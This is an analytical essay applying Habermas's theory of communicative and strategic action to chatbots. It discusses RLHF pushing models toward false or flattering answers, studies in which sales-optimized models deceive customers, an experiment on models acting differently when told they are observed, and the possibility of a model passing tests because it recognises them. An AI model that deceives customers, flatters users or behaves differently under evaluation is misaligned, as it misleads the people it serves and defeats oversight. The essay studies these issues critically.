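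Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, set out the usual procedure, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human raters rank alternative replies to the same prompt. Developers then fit a *reward model*, which learns to predict the rankings, and train the language model to produce replies that score well. The training maximises the average of

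*r* − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where *r* is the reward for a reply, π₀ is the model before this training and π the model after it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities that the model gives to different replies have drifted from where they began. The number β sets the price of drifting.

At the maximum, each reply's probability is proportional to its initial probability multiplied by e^(*r*/β). Suppose a customer asks whether a second-hand boiler is reliable. The initial model says "It has broken down twice", which is true, 90% of the time, and "It has never given any trouble" 10% of the time. Raters preferred the cheerful answer, so the reward model scores it one point higher. Training raises the probability of the false answer from 10% to 23% if β is 1, and to 86% if β is 0.25.

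A string of gibberish might, through some quirk of the reward model, score a point higher than the lie, even though the initial model would produce it only once in a billion replies. Even with β at 0.25, the trained model would produce it about once in two million. The penalty for drifting from the initial model keeps the wording ordinary. It does much less to keep the model honest, because "It has never given any trouble" is ordinary English that people have written many times, sometimes falsely. Developers who use this penalty in effect hold the system to the comprehension condition and leave its honesty to the reward.

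The reward need not favour lies. Raters who check facts will reward correct answers, but they may also reward agreement. Tappin's *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* cites a study in *Science* that reportedly found that mid-2025 chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The study compared finished chatbots with people, so it does not show which stage of training produced the difference.

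Batu El and James Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested the effect of training more directly. They trained language models to win over simulated shoppers, voters and social media users, all played by a language model. In the results they highlight, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. They report that this happened even when they instructed the models to stay truthful. Simulated shoppers may be easier or harder to fool than real ones, so the study is weak evidence of how well such deception would work on people. But it does show that honesty learned from human text can weaken under ordinary commercial incentives.

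*Machine Bullshit* (Kaiqu Liang and colleagues, 2025) takes its title term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, for whom a bullshitter, unlike a liar, doesn't care whether what he says is true. Liang and colleagues compared what a model asserted with what it appeared to believe, which they estimated from the probabilities it gave to the answers when asked directly. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model's claims followed its apparent beliefs much less closely. If the estimate is sound, the training weakened the connection that a sincere speaker maintains between belief and assertion, and did not merely make the models mistaken.

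### Does a model assert anything?

So far this report has used "lie" and "claim" for what models produce, but many philosophers doubt that the words apply. Williams and Bayne (2024) collect the arguments on both sides in *Chatting with Bots*. In favour of the view that chatbots make assertions, they point out that giving information is arguably part of what chatbots are for. Chatbots also seem to use words for different purposes. A false sentence is acceptable if the user asked for a short story, but not if she asked what dose of a medicine to take. And when someone challenges a chatbot, it will typically defend, explain or retract what it said.

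A chatbot that says a shelf will hold forty kilos can usually supply a calculation on request. This is close to Habermas's warranty, the speaker's undertaking to give reasons if the hearer asks. But Habermas's hearer relies on the speaker's commitment, and a calculation alone does not show that anyone has made one.

Williams and Bayne consider four objections to the view that chatbots make assertions: chatbots don't understand what they produce, they lack beliefs and intentions, they can't reason about other minds, and they don't stand in the right relation to the norms of assertion. They think each objection shows only a partial lack. They compare chatbots to a toddler who answers "What did you do today?" with "Zoo!" The toddler is doing more than making a noise but may not yet be making a full assertion, so they call her a *proto-asserter* and propose the same status for chatbots.

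Part of Williams and Bayne's evidence comes from inside the models. They report an experiment in which Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found patterns of activity in two LLaMA models that tracked whether a statement was true. When Marks and Tegmark shifted the activity along these patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. Williams and Bayne conclude that such models probably have states at least somewhat like beliefs. This evidence supports the possibility of lying as much as that of sincere assertion, since a liar also needs to keep track of what is true.

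Butlin and Viebahn (2025), as Williams and Bayne describe their position, take the stricter view that a system can assert only if others can sanction it for getting things wrong. Hearers must keep track of its credibility, it must respond to their doing so, and losing credibility must be bad for it. Butlin and Viebahn allow that some chatbots meet the first two conditions, but not the third. They imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer recalibrates itself. It responds to criticism, but the presses don't punish it because it has nothing to lose.

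A language-trained optimizer might meet this criterion, because a system whose goal depends on hearers trusting it loses something when they stop. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that having interests would probably require being conscious or caring about something, and pursuing a goal may not amount to caring. If it does, the optimizer becomes capable of assertion because it has something to gain from being believed. Habermas would expect a capacity for honest speech to come first and strategic use to depend on it, but here the interest in being believed comes first.

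Almotahari reaches the opposite conclusion by appealing to respect. On his account, a cooperative speaker has *discursive respect* for her partner, meaning she is disposed to give proper weight to what the partner wants from the conversation and to act accordingly. When people do something together, this respect creates a duty to return it. It is wrong, for example, to ask a lost stranger whether he needs help and then walk off as soon as he begins to answer. But a person who closes the browser tab while a chatbot is in mid-sentence owes it nothing. Almotahari infers that the chatbot had no discursive respect for her, because she would otherwise have owed it some in return. Since the paradigm of assertion is telling someone something within a cooperative exchange, he concludes that chatbots can't assert.

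Almotahari infers that chatbots do not show us respect from the fact that we can close the tab without wronging them. This inference is questionable. He allows that we may speak with discursive respect to very young children or pets without their owing us any in return, so whether a duty arises depends partly on who would owe it or who could suffer if it were breached. A system could be disposed to get things right for its user even if nobody could wrong it by closing a window. Almotahari anticipates this objection and replies that a disposition without the power to oblige others would not be the same kind of thing as respect. That may be true, but then his argument shows that chatbots lack a moral standing and leaves open whether they are reliably helpful. He was writing about models of early 2025, but greater skill in later models would not by itself answer him, because he thinks chatbots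 lack this standing because nothing can make them "feel small".

Others are quicker to treat the speaker's moral status as decisive. Schlangen (2025) considers two arguments from the premise that assertion requires personhood: that language models are not persons and so do not assert, and that they do assert and so are persons. He chooses the first and classes what chatbots produce as "loose talk". Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, argue similarly that a chatbot can offer only a rote apology, because it is not the kind of moral agent that can do what an apology is for. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, thinks responsibility for a chatbot's words seems to belong to the chatbot itself, so either chatbots don't speak or we need a broader notion of responsibility.

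Monti argues from Habermas that a claim to truth depends on the speaker's relation to the world, a claim to rightness on her relations with other people, and a claim to sincerity on her inner life. A chatbot has only text that other people produced while standing in those relations. Monti's case is strongest for rightness and sincerity. When a chatbot writes "I'm so sorry for your loss", a grieving user has no later conduct from which to judge whether it meant this. His case is weaker for truth, because a system connected to a thermometer or a timetable can check some of its statements, and in Habermas's account hearers contest the truth of a sentence far more often by looking at the facts than at the speaker.

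### Whose strategy is it?

If models don't assert, they may not deceive anyone either. *AI Assertion*, the PhilEvents announcement for a June 2025 conference in Graz, asks whether artificial agents can lie and deceive or whether only a fully fledged human agent can. Habermas sorts actions by the participants' attitudes, so a system without attitudes would act neither strategically nor communicatively.

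Some orchids look and smell so much like female bees that males try to mate with them and carry off the pollen. The orchid has no strategy, but its deception works only because there are real female bees. Similarly, a sentence that nobody asserts can mislead a hearer who is used to trusting assertions. An imitation can therefore depend on what it imitates even when no one is pretending. This is another reason to reject the argument that whatever depends on communicative language use must share its orientation toward understanding.

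When a chatbot's speech serves a strategic aim, that aim often belongs to someone other than the model. Suppose a firm trains a chatbot to sell boilers and rewards it for each sale, and the chatbot falsely tells a customer that the boiler comes with a ten-year guarantee. Nobody at the firm ever said that it did. Williams and Bayne discuss Philip Nickel's proposal that we treat machine speech as speech by proxy, as when a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to the shop to ask for flour. They object that in an ordinary chat nobody clearly plays the father's role. In the boiler case, the aim of selling boilers plausibly belongs to the firm, but the claim about the guarantee is hard to attribute to it. The firm's relation to the lie is roughly that of an employer who pays his salesmen only by commission and doesn't ask what they tell people.

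The customer can still contest the truth of the sentence, and she can complain that the firm had no right to let it stand. As with the wardrobe leaflet, her difficulty is with truthfulness, because she can't find anyone who meant it. Monti makes the related point that chatbots influence what their users want and decide, but the influence isn't reciprocal, since a user can't persuade the system as she could a friend. He adds that a chatbot able to show which training sources lay behind a statement would remove some of this concern, but not all.

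The case for calling the system strategic is stronger if it selects its sentences by predicting what this particular hearer will do. The orchid would keep its bee-like appearance even if bees' preferences changed. An optimizer that switches from promoting the guarantee to promoting lower fuel bills when the customer mentions that she is short of money is adapting to another person's decision, as Habermas's strategic actors do. Whether it also has an attitude, in the sense he intended, matters for whether we can blame it, but matters much less to the customer, who is steered either way.

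### A debate about consciousness, with and without an audience

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) take this functional approach in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* and claim to have found strategic action in an experiment. They had four copies of GPT-5.2 debate whether artificial intelligence has consciousness, in sessions of ten rounds and forty messages. The experiment had 100 sessions, 20 under each of five conditions, which differed only in an opening notice. The first notice said that university researchers were strictly observing and evaluating the models. The second left out the university, and the third replaced the researchers with an automated auditing system. The fourth said that nobody was observing the models, and the fifth said that university researchers were the intended audience but were not monitoring them.

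The main measure was the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo compared this ratio in the first and last rounds of each session.

| What the notice said | Average rise in word variety | Average message length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers are observing | 24.9% | 1,205 |
| Observed, no institution named | 24.2% | 1,208 |
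| An automated system is observing | 22.2% | 1,201 |
| Nobody is observing | 20.6% | 1,198 |
| An audience, but no monitoring | 17.7% | 1,239 |

Word variety differed across the five conditions by more than chance would usually produce (p = .031). But when Covas and Hidalgo Toledo compared the conditions in pairs and corrected for the number of comparisons, they found a significant difference only between observation by university researchers and the unmonitored audience. The difference between being observed and being unobserved, the subject of the paper's title, was 4.3 percentage points and not significant. The automated auditor's condition did not differ significantly from any other, so the claim that models respond to whether the observer is human rests on a ranking that could be due to chance. The messages written for an audience were clearly longer, but only by about 3%.

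The two researchers also read the messages. They found the same philosophical positions in every condition, but the models used more numbered lists and bold headings when observed and more flowing prose when unobserved. They conclude that the models stop seeking understanding under surveillance and begin to perform, as courtiers do.

The measurements are too weak to support that conclusion. People also speak more formally in front of an examiner, and a doctoral candidate who numbers her points at her defence may be trying as hard as ever to be understood. Habermas's strategic speaker adapts to others to get something from them, but the experiment gave the models nothing to gain and didn't check whether they said anything false or misleading. A simpler explanation is that a model continues a text the way similar texts continue, and human documents that begin by announcing an evaluation tend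 to be more formal. The experiment also had no condition without a notice, so we can't tell which notices changed the models' style.

### Changing strangers' minds

*I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2025) applies Habermas to persuasion. It draws on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Posters award a "delta" to commenters who change their mind. Dönmez and Falenska used 13,504 posts on social and political subjects and about 865,000 comments, 7,254 of which had earned a delta. All date from before 2016, so no language model wrote them. They then gave each post to three models with the words "You have one chance to change my view" and collected one reply from each.

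The models were Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo, which were already old when the paper appeared. The researchers ran automatic classifiers on all the texts to detect nine social signals, including knowledge, trust, support and similarity. They call these signals illocutionary intents, but detecting warmth in a sentence does not establish which illocutionary act, in Austin's sense, its author performed.

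Human comments that changed someone's mind had 84% higher odds of conveying knowledge than other comments, and 58% higher odds of conveying similarity. The models' replies conveyed both less often than the successful human comments did. Almost all of the models' replies conveyed trust, often by opening with a phrase like "I understand your perspective", but trust was the second rarest signal among the successful human comments.

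Someone who says "I understand your perspective" claims to have grasped what the other person thinks, and usually invites a kinder reading of the objection that follows. But when a model uses the phrase in nearly every reply, it gives the poster no evidence that the model has understood their particular post, just as a seller who calls every horse "sound" gives buyers no evidence about any one horse. If the phrase still softens readers, that is because people have generally used it more selectively than the model does. This is a small, clear example of dependence through pretence, but it doesn't show whether the model aims at agreement.

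Dönmez and Falenska showed crowdworkers 100 posts, each with a human comment that had changed the poster's mind and a reply by GPT-3.5-turbo. Three workers judged each set. By majority vote, they thought the machine's reply more likely to change the poster's mind in 83% of cases. They also agreed with 92 of the machine's replies and 66 of the human ones. The 83% figure is based on guesses about how the posters would react, and nobody knows whether the machine's replies would have changed their minds.

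The study is less informative about strategic use than its subject suggests. People who post on ChangeMyView ask others to try to change their minds, so a commenter who tries has no hidden aim. A reply that gave a poster a good argument would be communicative, whether a person or a machine wrote it. It could still be strategic in its means if it relied on a show of sympathy that the poster would discount once he learned that every poster got it.

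### What behaviour can show about orientation

That last condition suggests a way to classify the influence without settling what, if anything, the system is after. We can tell the hearer how the system chooses its words and see whether she still accepts what it says. Suppose some of the boiler firm's customers learn that the chatbot is rewarded for sales and that it brings up fuel bills with people who seem short of money. If what it says about fuel bills is accurate, many of them may buy a boiler anyway. If sales collapse, the firm's success depended on concealment, and the use of language was strategic in Habermas's original sense.

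It is hard to find out whether a system is oriented toward understanding, because a strategic speaker and a communicative one will give the same answer when honesty serves the strategic speaker's goal. A long record of helpful replies about train times is therefore weak evidence. Cases where honesty would work against the system's goal are more informative. One could look at whether a system selling a product mentions a defect that would lose it the sale, or whether it drops its recommendation when the customer gives a good reason against it.

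A capable optimizer that can tell it is being tested might pass such tests because it has something to gain by passing. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo therefore raised a good question, though word variety is a poor way to answer it. An experiment that kept their notices but counted concealed defects would bear much more directly on Habermas's distinction. It would also need many cases in which the system had no sign of being tested. These are difficult to arrange, because even a realistic customer who never buys anything is a sign of a test.

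Marks and Tegmark's method might reveal that a model internally represents a statement as false while telling a customer that it is true, which would at least rule out a mistake. Liang and colleagues' comparison of a model's claims with its apparent beliefs could do the same. But both methods bear on sincerity, and a seller who, fearing a fine, admits that his horse is lame is sincere too. Sincerity is one condition of communicative action in Habermas's sense, and the weak form requires little more than sincerity and truth. The strong form also rests on norms that speaker and hearer share, and showing it would require evidence that the system treats the hearer's reasons as reasons, which neither method measures.

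Asking the system which attitude it has doesn't help much. Habermas thought that speakers generally know their own attitude, though he allowed that they can deceive themselves. But a model that says it only wants to help you understand has learned from many people who wrote the same thing, and it would probably write it whether or not it were true. The same goes for a model that confesses to manipulation after a user has repeatedly accused it.

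It is therefore easier to rule out a communicative orientation from behaviour than to establish one. If a system hides a fact from a customer because she would not buy if she knew it, it was not seeking her free acceptance in that exchange, however many honest replies it has given before. Showing that it never does this would require evidence from situations where deceiving a customer would have benefited the system and nothing suggested that anyone would check.
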